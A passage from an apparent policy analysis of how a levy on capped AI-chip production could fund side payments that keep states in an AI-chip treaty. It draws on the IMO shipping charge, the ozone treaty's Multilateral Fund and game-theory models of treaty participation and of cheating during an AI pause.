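Other objections concerned the fund itself. President Trump complained that it would create a new bureaucracy to spend other people's money. A shipping industry source told AFP that the industry was "highly sceptical of the IMO's ability to manage global financial flows", according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*. Some delegations also doubted that a treaty on air pollution could legally require payments at all, as MundoMaritimo's *OMI aplaza nuevamente la adopción del Marco de Cero Emisiones Netas* (2026) reports. The EPA faced much the same doubt when it considered charging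 for CFC quotas. A chip treaty could avoid it by explicitly authorising the levy from the start.

The International Chamber of Shipping had strongly supported the fees and the fund, and shipping companies feared that without a global rule they would face a different one in every region. But by the end of November 2026, 107 shipping organisations were asking for a compromise (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Carbon-Pricing Deal Appears Headed for Another Delay*). Chip makers might also accept one levy to avoid several uncoordinated ones, which together could exceed the whole scarcity rent.

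### Willing states or everyone at once

Levies collected by national governments have the better record of actually raising money. France needed only its own parliament's approval to tax airline tickets, and it went ahead even though other governments refused to join. The IMO spent years designing a charge that would cover almost the entire world shipping fleet, but the plan stalled at the last step. However, the states that were willing to act alone gave little. The shipping charge would have raised more than forty times as much in a year as France reserved for aid from its ticket levy.

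The oil spill funds suggest that a treaty body can collect from companies in many countries if states have joined voluntarily and the charge is small. The funds' members can also change the charge at each annual meeting, whereas the IMO could take almost two years to change a rate written into MARPOL. Demand for chips can change a lot in that time, so a chip treaty would need a body with the power to adjust the rate within agreed limits.

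The United States had one vote at the IMO and no formal veto, but it could penalise states that depend on access to American ports and markets. That power helped turn a 47-vote majority in April 2025 into an 8-vote defeat in October, although the two votes were on different questions. Supporters then spent a year making concessions to opponents, including the United States, which opposed any mandatory charge.

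### Whether earmarking adds money

An earmarked levy is a charge whose proceeds are reserved by rule for a stated purpose. The IMO argues that its charge is not a tax because the payments would go to a dedicated fund rather than to national treasuries. Earmarking can make a charge more acceptable to those who expect to benefit, but it doesn't guarantee that they end up with more money.

Suppose a government plans to give €10 billion in aid and then raises €200 million from an earmarked levy. If it counts the levy towards that €10 billion, it can cut its other aid by €200 million. The fund financed by the levy receives its money, but poorer countries as a group receive nothing extra. France counts its ticket levy revenue as development aid. Nobody can observe how much aid France would have given without the levy, so the levy's yield is at best an upper limit on the aid it added.

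Governments find it harder to replace existing aid with levy money when that money never passes through their budgets. The oil spill funds bill companies for compensation that governments would mostly not have paid. The carbon credits gave the Adaptation Fund money that no treasury had held, though donors might have given more without it. A chip levy paid straight to an international fund would have the same advantage. A rich state could still cut its ordinary aid to countries that received chip money, and a treaty could do little about that beyond requiring states to publish both figures.

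Earmarking also doesn't settle how much each purpose gets. Smith and colleagues warned that the shipping revenue was too small both to reward clean fuels and to meet developing countries' needs, so the two aims would compete. The charge had won support in 2025 partly because it offered something to each side. Negotiators who promised the same chip revenue to inspectors, displaced companies and foreign governments would face this problem as soon as the cap raised less than they had forecast.

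### What this means for a chip levy

A handful of producing states could collect a chip levy without a worldwide vote by changing their own laws, as France did, because almost every advanced AI chip passes through a few companies. Other states could not shield their buyers by refusing to sign, since the maker would pay the levy before the chip left the factory. TSMC would need at least several years to move its packaging plants to another country, whereas a shipowner can register a ship under another flag fairly easily.

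Opponents could complain about the cost to consumers, as they did over shipping. The cap would cause that cost, and a levy kept within the scarcity rent would not add to it, but opponents would probably not distinguish between the two.

When a levy depends on only a few states, however, each can do more damage by refusing to cooperate. The shipping charge was approved by 63 states despite 16 opponents, but a single essential producing state could wreck a chip levy by refusing to enforce the cap. If Taiwan tried to tax chips at the packaging plant against American wishes, it would risk a dispute with the United States, which it depends on for its defence and which has threatened sanctions over a much smaller charge. A levy therefore seems unlikely to last without American consent.

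Even if the United States consented to a chip levy, it might not give the money away. On rough estimates, a levy with a 30 per cent cut in output would raise between $21 billion and $106 billion in its first year, about two to nine times what the shipping charge would have raised. France has been willing to share about €200 million a year. Governments have generally funded international bodies, including the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, through agreed state contributions, and no state has handed over revenue on the scale of a chip levy under any of the levies described here.

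Producing states might find it easier to share a fixed part of the revenue and keep the rest. They could write that part into the treaty as a percentage of quotas for the international body to sell, so that no legislature had to approve the transfer each year. They would also have to reject offers to replace the payment with investment, because a chip maker that could meet its obligation by building a profitable data centre abroad would choose a country with cheap power and wealthy customers, whether or not the cap had harmed that country.

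## When payments can persuade states to join and stay

Even if producing states agreed to share the chip revenue, a fund could get reluctant states to join the cap and stay in it only by paying each one enough to make membership worthwhile. Economists call such transfers side payments and have studied them mainly for pollution treaties, where every state would like the others to bear the cost.

A state will join a cap if

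b − c + p ≥ s

where b is what the state gains from the cap, c is what the cap costs it, p is the payment it receives, and s is what it would get by staying out. This is the participation condition. It has to hold every year, because a state that was right to join may later do better by leaving. There is also a budget condition, which is that all the payments together can't exceed the money in the fund.

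The value of staying out is the hardest of these to estimate, because it depends on what the other states would do. A state gains nothing by refusing to join if the others would then abandon the cap, but if they would keep it, the state gets some of the reduction in risk without being bound by the cap.

### Why few states cooperate unpaid

Suppose five identical countries share a pollution problem. Each unit that any country cuts is worth $1 billion to every country, and a country that cuts x units pays x²/2 billion dollars. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because a second would cost it more than it gains. Countries in an agreement count one another's gains too, so each member cuts three units in an agreement of three and four units in an agreement of four.

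| Members of the agreement | Each member's net gain ($ billion) | Each outsider's net gain ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | – |

All five do best on average if everybody joins, but any one of them could then get $16.5 billion instead of $12.5 billion by leaving while the other four stay. A member of a group of four would also gain by leaving. A member of a group of three gets $6.5 billion whether it stays or leaves, so three is the largest group that lasts. With these costs and benefits, the limit is three however many countries there are. Among 100 countries, an agreement with three members would raise total cuts from 100 units to 106, compared with 10,000 if everybody joined.

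The best-known version of this result is in Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). An agreement is self-enforcing if states keep to it because doing so is in their own interest, since no outside authority can compel them. In one of Barrett's two models, states choose whether to join and how much pollution to cut. In the other, they interact repeatedly and can punish cheats, but only with punishments they would not later prefer to call off. In both models, agreements achieve little when many countries share the problem.

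This is less discouraging for a chip cap than for a climate treaty, because a chip cap needs only the few producing states, though any one of them could make it fail.

### Paying states to join

In the five-country example, three members could pay a fourth country to join. The fourth would lose $1.5 billion by joining, while each existing member would gain $2.5 billion. If each member paid the newcomer $0.5 billion, the newcomer would be no worse off, and each of the three would have $8.5 billion instead of $6.5 billion.

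But each of the three could now get $10.5 billion by leaving, if the others carried on. The payment that persuades the newcomer to join also gives the states that pay a reason to leave. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, therefore concluded that members can use transfers they finance themselves to expand an agreement, possibly to every country, but only if states make some form of binding commitment.

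*Modesty pays* (Finus 2004) objects that this result follows almost trivially from assuming that some countries will cooperate whatever their incentives. Those countries can recruit others, but an agreement that relies on them is not self-enforcing. A chip treaty would need an actual source of commitment, such as an international body with its own share of quotas to sell.

Differences between countries can also give some of them a reason to keep paying others to cooperate. *International Cooperation for Sale* (Barrett, 2001) considers a world in which some countries gain much more from an agreement than others. Countries with little to gain won't cut pollution unless somebody pays them, so the countries with the most to gain can't rely on them to act unpaid. If those countries stop paying, they lose the cuts they were buying. *Can international environmental cooperation be bought?* (Fuentes-Albero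 and Rubio, 2010) solves a similar game for countries that differ in either the cost of cutting pollution or the damage they suffer from it. It finds that these differences have no important effect on cooperation by themselves, so the payments are essential.

### When the prospect of payment keeps states out

Payments can also make staying out more attractive. *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement* (Hoel and Schneider, 1997) studies a treaty whose members pay outsiders to cut pollution. It assumes that a country that stays out suffers a loss, such as damage to its reputation or exclusion from trade agreements, and that this loss grows with the number of members. That pressure keeps many countries in when there are no payments, but payments weaken the incentive to join because a country that joins stops receiving money and starts paying it.

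| Countries in total | Members without payments | Members with payments |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 | 14 | 3 |
| 100 | 54 | 3 |

Pollution can also end up higher. If 100 countries would emit 100 units with no controls and the ideal cut is 60 per cent, emissions are about 82 units without payments and 98 with them. Outsiders cut more when members pay them, but too few members remain to pay for deep cuts.

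These figures come from one numerical example, in which all countries have the same costs and decide only once. Hoel and Schneider urge caution in drawing policy conclusions from it. They also assume that payments don't change how embarrassing it is to be an outsider. If payments make staying out more respectable, the effect is stronger than they estimate.

A chip fund that paid only members would avoid the direct version of this problem. But a state that intended to join anyway might delay if it saw others rewarded for their reluctance. Fixing the payment formula before states decide, and basing it on facts such as past chip output, would give them less reason to wait.

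### A three-state example for chips

The competitive chip example shows how the conditions work together. A cap of 8 million chips costs buyers $200 billion a year. A levy collects $160 billion of this, and the remaining $40 billion is a loss to buyers that nobody else gains. Suppose three states buy all the chips. State A buys half and is very worried about AI risk. State B buys a tenth and hosts factories that the cap depends on. State C buys the rest and can make its own chips.

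If A or B refuses to join, there is no cap, so staying out is worth nothing to either. If C refuses, the others go ahead. C then benefits from some of the reduction in risk, and its companies keep buying chips at the old price. Together, these two benefits are worth $30 billion a year to C.

| $ billion a year | Benefit from lower risk | Cost to chip buyers | Value of staying out | Payment needed |
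|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 150 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| State B | 15 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| State C | 40 | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 205 | 200 | – | 75 |

The fund can afford the $75 billion and has $85 billion left. In a pollution treaty without a levy, A would have to fund the payments from its own net gain of $50 billion, which isn't enough.

The levy therefore removes the need for a generous state to finance the others. But its revenue comes from chip buyers and is not new wealth. The three states lose $200 billion as buyers and can get back at most $160 billion, so the reduction in risk has to be worth at least $40 billion a year to them to leave them better off as a group. Because C can stay out, the required value rises to $70 billion. If the reduction were worth only $50 billion to the three states, no division of the money would satisfy them all.

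C might also ask for much more than it needs. Once B has received its $5 billion, C could hold out for the remaining $155 billion, and the other states can't observe how much C values staying out. According to *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory study of the Montreal Protocol, developing countries had a relatively strong position in the negotiations over side payments but did not exploit it. In negotiations over a chip treaty, states with a similar advantage might use it.

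### States that expect a decisive advantage

Compensating C is affordable because staying out gives it only cheaper chips. If C also expected to overtake its rivals in AI while they held back, staying out could be worth far more to it. If it were worth $165 billion a year, compensating C would take the entire net gain that the cap creates for all three states. Above that, any payment large enough to persuade C would leave someone else worse off.

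Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, provide a simple way to think about that price. In their model, two powers have agreed to restrict AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them, winning an AI race is worth W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. A state that cheats first starts a race, which ends in catastrophe with probability D. If there is no catastrophe, the state wins with probability V. It keeps the agreement if

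W × (1 − D) × V < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest a W of 1.5 and a D of 10 per cent as reasonable values. Neither side would then cheat unless it had at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If a state's chance were 80 per cent, cheating would be worth 1.08, so a payment worth 0.08, or 8 per cent of everything the state values about the existing balance of power, would be enough to keep it in the agreement. For comparison, 8 per cent of the output of a $20 trillion economy is $1.6 trillion a year, about fifteen times the highest first-year estimate of chip revenue.

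The payment needed also rises quickly as states become more ambitious. Aarne and Petrie say that W could be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources as much as what they already have. With a W of 5 and the same odds, the payment would have to be worth 2.6 times the state's whole position under the agreement. But a high enough risk of catastrophe makes cheating unattractive without any payment. With a W of 1.5, no payment is needed once the risk exceeds one-third, even for a state certain to win if catastrophe is avoided.

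Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe probably makes the agreement look too stable. A promise of future revenue is also a poor substitute for security, because a state that falls behind in military power can't be sure the winner will keep paying it.

### How the temptation grows during a pause

A payment that persuades states to sign an agreement may not keep them in it two years later. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause frontier AI development but continue safety research. One country is six months behind the other, which is close to Finke's estimate of about seven months for the gap between the United States and China.

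Each country values its survival at 1 and control over the future at another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. These assumptions give each country four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Value |
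|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that cheats successfully gains 0.7 compared with keeping the agreement. If inspectors catch it in time, its rival restarts development and the cheating country loses 1.5. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 per cent, even though about two in three attempts would still succeed at that level.

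The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to catch a country that starts cheating. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a country that starts later has more of it and catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to reach the paused leader at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. Inspectors must then work more intensively to have the same chance of catching it, which costs more.

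| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Inspection cost to each country | Value of pausing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so neither country will accept an inspection cost above 1.5. The cost reaches that limit at month 18.9, after which a voluntary agreement no longer works. Halving the cost delays that point to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out a voluntary agreement from the start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to start at the original inspection cost.

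The dates depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and describes the results as illustrations. The model treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive defeat, but in Gan's simulation a leader that waited the full three years would still be first to reach AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If the model used the much higher race risks from the scenario on which Gan bases the simulation, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. Its threat to restart would then not be credible, and the agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

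#### Adding payments to the model

Gan's model has no side payments, but one is easy to add. Suppose a chip levy paid each country an amount worth 0.1 for as long as it kept the pause, and a country that cheated lost the money even if inspectors missed the cheating. Keeping the agreement would be worth 2.6 instead of 2.5. This would lower the temptation to cheat and raise the amount each country would spend on inspections. The agreement would last until about month 26, seven months longer than without the payment.

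If the leader paid the 0.1 to the follower instead, the agreement would last until about month 22. The payment helps because the follower is the harder country to deter by then. But a payment of 0.3 would make the agreement impossible from the start, because the leader would gain too little from it.

A payment of 0.1, however, is a tenth of the value a country places on its own survival. The model doesn't convert these units to dollars, but a share of chip revenue seems unlikely to be worth that much to a great power. A payment of 0.7 would eliminate the gain from successful cheating, but that seems well out of reach.

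The cap itself might do more than the payments. In Gan's model, the time available for a response shrinks because computing power keeps growing. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the last workable date falls at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. A cap on chip output would slow this growth, and eventually stop it if new chips only replaced old ones. The follower's catch-up time would then stop shrinking, unless the follower found more efficient software or made chips in secret.

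Payments are most useful for states that worry about lost sales or higher prices. A state that expects to dominate its rivals will probably keep to a cap only if it fears the race enough and expects inspectors to catch it cheating. A payment could change such a state's decision only if the decision was already close.

### Payments or trade restrictions

The participation condition can also hold because staying out has become more costly. In the three-state example, the other members could pay C $70 billion a year, or threaten trade restrictions that would cost it $70 billion a year if it stayed out. They could also combine a smaller payment with a smaller threat. If a threat works, it costs the members almost nothing because they don't have to impose the restrictions, whereas they would have to keep making the payment every year.

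If a threat of trade restrictions fails, carrying it out usually hurts the countries that made it. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) notes that trade restrictions could enforce both participation and compliance, but that powerful ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. States may doubt that members will carry out a threat that harms their own exporters, and may see the threat as unfair, particularly if they had no part in writing the rules.

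The obvious restriction for a chip treaty is for members to refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, as the draft by Scher and colleagues proposes. Under a binding cap, members can credibly threaten small buyers with this, because other customers want the same chips. In the competitive example, refusing a state that buys 10 per cent of chips would lower the price from $40,000 to about $35,600 and the scarcity rent from $160 billion to $124 billion.

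Refusing to sell to a state that buys 40 per cent of the chips would eliminate the rent, because even at a price of $20,000, the cost of production, the remaining customers would buy only 7.2 million chips, which is less than the cap allows. Members would have to tighten the cap or lose the revenue that pays for other states' cooperation. Threatening to cut off sales is also a weak deterrent against a state that can make its own chips, since losing imports gives it a stronger reason to build more factories.

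Threats can work against a treaty too, as American pressure over the shipping charge showed. A fund could compensate a small state for some of the losses from such threats, but probably not for losing a military protector.

A state can accept payments without appearing to give in to a threat, and they give it something to lose after it has joined. But payments can also encourage states to stay out in the hope of being paid later, a weakness that Hoel and Schneider identified. Trade restrictions discourage this, so the two measures can work better together than separately. The ozone treaty combined restrictions on trade with non-members and payments to developing countries that joined.

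## What the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund did and what it bought

Since 1991, richer members of the ozone treaty have financed its Multilateral Fund, which pays to help developing members stop making and using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Fund has approved $4.38 billion for 144 countries, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty. But the Fund is weaker evidence than it seems that payments can bring states into an agreement that limits production, because these states had other reasons to join. Most of those reasons would be weaker or absent under a cap on AI chips.

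### The bargain of 1990

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave developing countries a ten-year grace period if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person each year. China and India stayed out anyway. Both expected to make many more refrigerators, and they argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to stop it. They asked for money to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and for the technology to make those chemicals themselves. India also wanted compliance to be required only if both were provided.

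GAO's *International Environment* (1997), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that relatively few developing countries agreed to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals in the first years after 1987. By 1990 it was clear that the treaty would fail without them. That May, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) told negotiators that nobody objected to a fund and that they had accepted the principle of additional money, according to a meeting record kept by the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

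In London the following month, the parties set up an interim fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference for the Interim Multilateral Fund* allowed them to add up to $80 million when more countries joined, which negotiators understood as $40 million each for China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by December 1992 the British government was telling Parliament that its contribution was a share of a $240 million fund (Hansard 1992). The parties also wrote into the treaty that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations would depend on the promised finance and technology. This gave India much of what it had wanted, but it did not plainly excuse a country from complying if the money came late.

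Donors also limited their commitments. They based contributions on the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, but capped each country's share at 25 per cent. The American share came to $13.3 million a year. They also agreed that the Fund would not set a precedent for other environmental problems.

### How a grant works

Before the Fund pays to convert a factory, such as one that uses CFCs to make refrigerators, the developing country's government draws up a country programme. The programme records who uses the chemicals, sets a timetable for ending their use and lists the projects that need money. The Fund pays for writing the programme, and often for a government office to carry it out. By May 1997 it had approved money for such offices in 81 countries.

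The World Bank, UNEP or one of two other UN agencies then prepares a proposal with the factory. It has to calculate the incremental cost, the extra cost of complying with the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8* commits the Fund to meeting "all agreed incremental costs". According to the *Appendices to Decision II/8*, these include new equipment, retraining, patents, and higher running costs for a limited period. The Fund takes account of any savings from the new process.

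In an invented example, a factory needs $2 million of equipment, $100,000 of retraining and $500,000 for more expensive materials during the transition. It saves $200,000 on energy, so the incremental cost is $2.4 million. If a multinational company owns 40 per cent of the factory, the Fund pays only the local owners' 60 per cent share, or $1.44 million. The conversion ends the use of 200 tonnes of CFCs a year, so the Fund pays $7.20 per kilogram of annual use.

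The agency arranges an outside review of the technology and cost, and the Fund's own staff then compare the proposal with past projects and suppliers' prices. GAO looked at ten projects approved in 1996 and found that staff reviews had reduced the cost of seven, by an average of 48 per cent. The cost of one fell from $8.91 to $2.80 per kilogram. A consultant's study of 23 earlier projects found smaller reductions and judged them significant but not excessive.

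An Executive Committee of seven donor and seven recipient countries makes the final decision. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, it decides by consensus if possible. Otherwise, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. If all fourteen members vote, that means at least ten votes, with at least four from each group. Neither group can therefore impose funding conditions or award money without support from the other.

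UNEP, the Fund's treasurer, pays the agency that runs the project. The agency also receives a fee, which in 1997 was 13 per cent of the grant, or $187,200 in the example. The Fund may not commit money before donors have paid it in.

The process was slow. By the end of 1996, recipients had completed only 45 per cent of approved projects, and agencies had spent $197 million of the $485 million approved for them. Some recipients tried to renegotiate their grants after the committee had approved them. Some companies refused to convert until the committee had approved their competitors' projects, presumably because they feared being undercut.

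The parties also disagreed about what the extra cost should be measured against. A negotiating paper kept by the Ozone Secretariat argued that developing countries' factories would have grown rapidly without the treaty, so the Fund should help pay for them to grow with safer technology. India and Malaysia proposed changing the list of eligible costs, and in 1994 the parties referred their proposal to a working group (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision VI/18*). The following year the Executive Committee decided not to pay for converting any factory built after July 1995, which removed the incentive to build a factory in order to be paid for converting it.

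A chip fund would face a harder version of this dispute. Chip sales are growing so fast that, if the fund accepted a country's own growth forecast, that country could claim compensation for many times its present output.

### Agreements to close chemical plants

The Fund sometimes pays for a factory that makes CFCs to close, because the factory may have nothing else to make, whereas a refrigerator factory can usually switch to other chemicals. The list of incremental costs allows this by including the premature retirement of plants.

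In 1999 the Executive Committee agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end CFC production over about ten years. It paid in yearly instalments as the two countries cut output. The Fund also paid to end production in smaller countries. A SciDev.Net news article on the 2003–2005 budget mentions a project to end all CFC production in Argentina (Mantell).

Many factories then switched to HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less, but the parties later decided to phase those out too. In 2013 the committee agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end HCFC production for most uses by 2030. TEAP expects the next stage of China's plan to need $23.5 million in 2027–2029.

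These agreements resemble a chip cap more than the refrigerator grants do, because they limited a whole country's output and paid the government for staying within the limits. They also let the government decide which factories would close first. But the limits fell to zero, so each country had a final bill. There would be no final bill under a chip cap that allowed some production indefinitely.

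### Early budgets and the cut of 2026

The parties agree on a new budget every three years, a process called replenishment. The figures below for the years to 2026 come from TEAP.

| Selected periods ($ million) | New contributions | Carried over or earned as interest | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240 | – | 240 |
| 1994–1996 | 455 | 55 | 510 |
| 2003–2005 | 474 | 99 | 573 |
| 2012–2014 | 400 | 50 | 450 |
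| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 526 | 439 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

Donors did not always pay what they had agreed to. By January 1997 the Fund had received about 80 per cent of the $688 million due for 1991–1996. Russia had paid none of its $54.8 million, and several other former Soviet states had paid nothing either.

The $965 million budget for 2024–2026 was by far the largest, but almost half of it was left over from earlier years. It was also meant to pay for reducing HFCs, which the parties had agreed to do in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. HFCs replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many products, and they don't harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Spending was slow to catch up. In December 2025 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, objected in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) that the Fund still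 had plenty of unspent money, and called this a missed opportunity.

In May 2026 the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) estimated that developing countries would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion for 2027–2029. In July, delegates disputed the estimate's method and data, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 17 July 2026* (2026), and asked for a supplementary report. By their November meeting in Kigali, the panel had lowered its range to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, allAfrica reported.

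The parties agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million was new money and $335 million was carried over. The total is 57 per cent of the panel's lower estimate. The new money is the smallest since the first three years, even before allowing for inflation. The Ozone Secretariat nevertheless describes the package as adequate.

The gap may overstate the harm to recipients. TEAP assumed that 19 more developing countries would ratify the Kigali Amendment by 2029. About $270 million of the range in its May estimate depends on how early the Fund pays for the same HFC plans, so a smaller budget could postpone some payments without cancelling them.

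Even so, earlier negotiations had ended closer to the experts' advice. Mantell reports that for 2003–2005 an expert group estimated the need at $548–600 million and developing countries asked for $924 million. The parties settled on $573 million. A state that joins a treaty for future payments has to trust donors through many such negotiations, and the 2026 result gives it less reason to do so.

### Why the American tax never paid for the Fund

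The United States kept its CFC tax separate from its contribution to the Fund. The tax revenue went into the general budget, while the Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department paid the contribution.

In 1993 alone the tax brought in $757 million, more than all donors together owed the Fund for the six years from 1991 to 1996. The American share for those six years was about $174 million, or $29 million a year. Congress could have covered a year's share with about 4 per cent of the 1993 receipts.

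The best precedent for taxing the scarcity rent and the best precedent for paying states to comply concern the same chemicals in the same years, but no government connected the tax to the payments. Congress shared very little of the windfall, although American companies would benefit if developing countries bought their substitutes, and Americans would benefit from a thicker ozone layer.

Receipts from the tax were already falling by the mid-1990s, but developing countries did not have to freeze their CFC use until 1999 and had until 2010 to end it. If the Fund had relied on the tax, its revenue would have dwindled before most of its costs came due. State contributions could continue after the scarcity rent had gone, but they made the Fund's size depend on what donors were willing to give.

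A chip levy would raise money in the same years that the cap imposed costs, but a fund would still need reserves or a promise of state contributions in case demand for chips fell.

### Whether the payments bought adherence

By May 1997, 110 developing countries had committed to the treaty. Supporters give the Fund much of the credit. The *Replenishment Report* (2023) from IGSD, an environmental advocacy group, attributes the treaty's success largely to how well the Fund works. In 2005 UNEP's director, Klaus Toepfer, said the treaty showed that developing countries would act once they had money and technology, according to Scoop's *Governments Plan UN-Managed Ozone-Conservation Regime*. However, IGSD published its report just before a funding decision, and UNEP manages the Fund's money and receives some of it.

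The timing fits their view but cannot prove it. The scale of contributions that the parties adopted in June 1990 lists 28 developing countries that had joined before the Fund existed, including Brazil, Mexico and Nigeria. They may have expected a fund, since governments had been discussing one for months.

#### The ban on trade with non-members

The strongest rival explanation for why countries joined is that staying out was becoming expensive. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also restricted imports of refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing CFCs from non-members. These measures took effect in the same years as the Fund, so the dates when countries joined do not show how much each contributed.

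The participation condition from the previous section helps to explain how the Fund and the trade penalty worked together. The Fund aimed to cancel out the cost of joining by paying the incremental cost, so a state only had to compare its benefits inside the treaty with those outside it. These were nearly equal for a small country, because its own emissions hardly affected the ozone layer and it would be protected whether it joined or not. Even a modest trade penalty could then make joining the better choice. Without the Fund, the penalty would have had to outweigh the whole cost of conversion.

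Taiwan's experience suggests that trade measures could sometimes work without payments. Taiwan could not join the treaty because of its disputed status, and it received no money from the Fund. It still ended its use of CFCs on the developed countries' schedule, largely to keep trading with members. Singapore joined the treaty but used too much of the chemicals per person to qualify for grants, so it paid into the Fund. Both economies depended heavily on exports, which made them unusually vulnerable to the threat of trade restrictions.

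The grants also seem unlikely to have decided small countries' foreign policy. By May 1997 ten countries had received 68 per cent of approved funding, and China alone had 26 per cent. More than 90 others shared about $159 million, an average of less than $1.8 million each over six years. That could pay for a government office and a few conversions.

China and India are the best evidence that the Fund persuaded countries to join the treaty. They had their own factories and large domestic markets, so they could have managed without imported CFCs. Both joined after the parties offered what they had asked for. But the trade measures also threatened their future exports of refrigerators and electronics, and may well have influenced when they joined.

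The Fund began supporting cuts in HFCs under the Kigali Amendment soon after 2016, but restrictions on trade in HFCs with countries outside the amendment do not start until 2033. By April 2026, 125 of the 144 eligible developing countries had ratified the amendment. This is some evidence that payments attract members before trade restrictions apply, though governments could anticipate the restrictions, and manufacturers were changing their products anyway.

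#### Substitutes, producers and health

Chemical companies found substitutes for CFCs faster and more cheaply than many people expected in 1987. This lowered the cost of complying for every country and kept the Fund's bills small. It would also have brought some countries into the treaty eventually, even without grants.

The companies that made CFCs stood to gain from phasing them out. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it was developing substitutes. A worldwide ban would force customers to buy the new products and stop foreign competitors from undercutting them with CFCs. Since the Fund pays for patents and royalties, some of its money probably went to the companies that owned the substitutes. Nvidia would have no comparable reason to welcome a cap unless the higher price more than made up for its lost sales.

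Rich countries also expected large health benefits at home, mainly from preventing skin cancer. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the United States long-term benefits of about $3.6 trillion in 1985 dollars, at a cost of $21 billion. Acting alone would still have brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion. These estimates depend heavily on the value placed on lives saved decades later, but on almost any assumptions the United States had good reason to cut its own use of ozone-depleting chemicals and to pay others to do the same, so the Fund's main donors did not need to be won over.

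#### Joining and complying

Payments may have mattered more for compliance than for membership. A trade ban can persuade a government to sign, but refrigerator factories still have to learn how to manage without CFCs, and customs officers need training to recognise smuggled ones. The Fund pays for both. It also created offices in dozens of governments to phase out the chemicals and report on progress, and officials in them have a reason to press reluctant ministries to comply.

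By 2005 developing countries had cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals by more than 60 per cent, according to UNEP. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which openly criticises the Fund, says they are ahead of schedule on HCFCs too.

The evidence suggests that the money probably determined when China and India joined, and had little effect on whether most small states did. It helped nearly all recipients comply. An average of about $125 million a year was enough to do this because the trade ban and the substitutes had already made staying out unattractive.

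### Where chips differ

A chip fund would deal with far fewer companies than the Multilateral Fund, which has approved 10,363 projects because businesses all over the world used ozone-depleting chemicals. Having so many projects made the work slow to administer, but it let reviewers compare one refrigerator factory's costs with those of hundreds of others. Nobody could check TSMC's claims that way, because it has no comparable rival.

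AI chips, unlike CFCs, have no harmless substitute. Countries that gave up CFCs still had refrigerators, and the Fund pays higher running costs only for a transition period. According to allAfrica, the Fund's estimated needs fall to between $600 million and $700 million in 2033–2035 as countries finish converting. A chip cap is meant to leave the world with less computing power, and a chip that did the same work without counting towards the cap would defeat that purpose. The cost and the need for payments would therefore last as long as the cap.

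CFCs had little military value, so a country that kept making them gained cheap refrigerators and some illicit trade. Paying the incremental cost of compliance, as the Fund does, would not be enough to persuade a country that expected AI chips to give it an advantage over its rivals.

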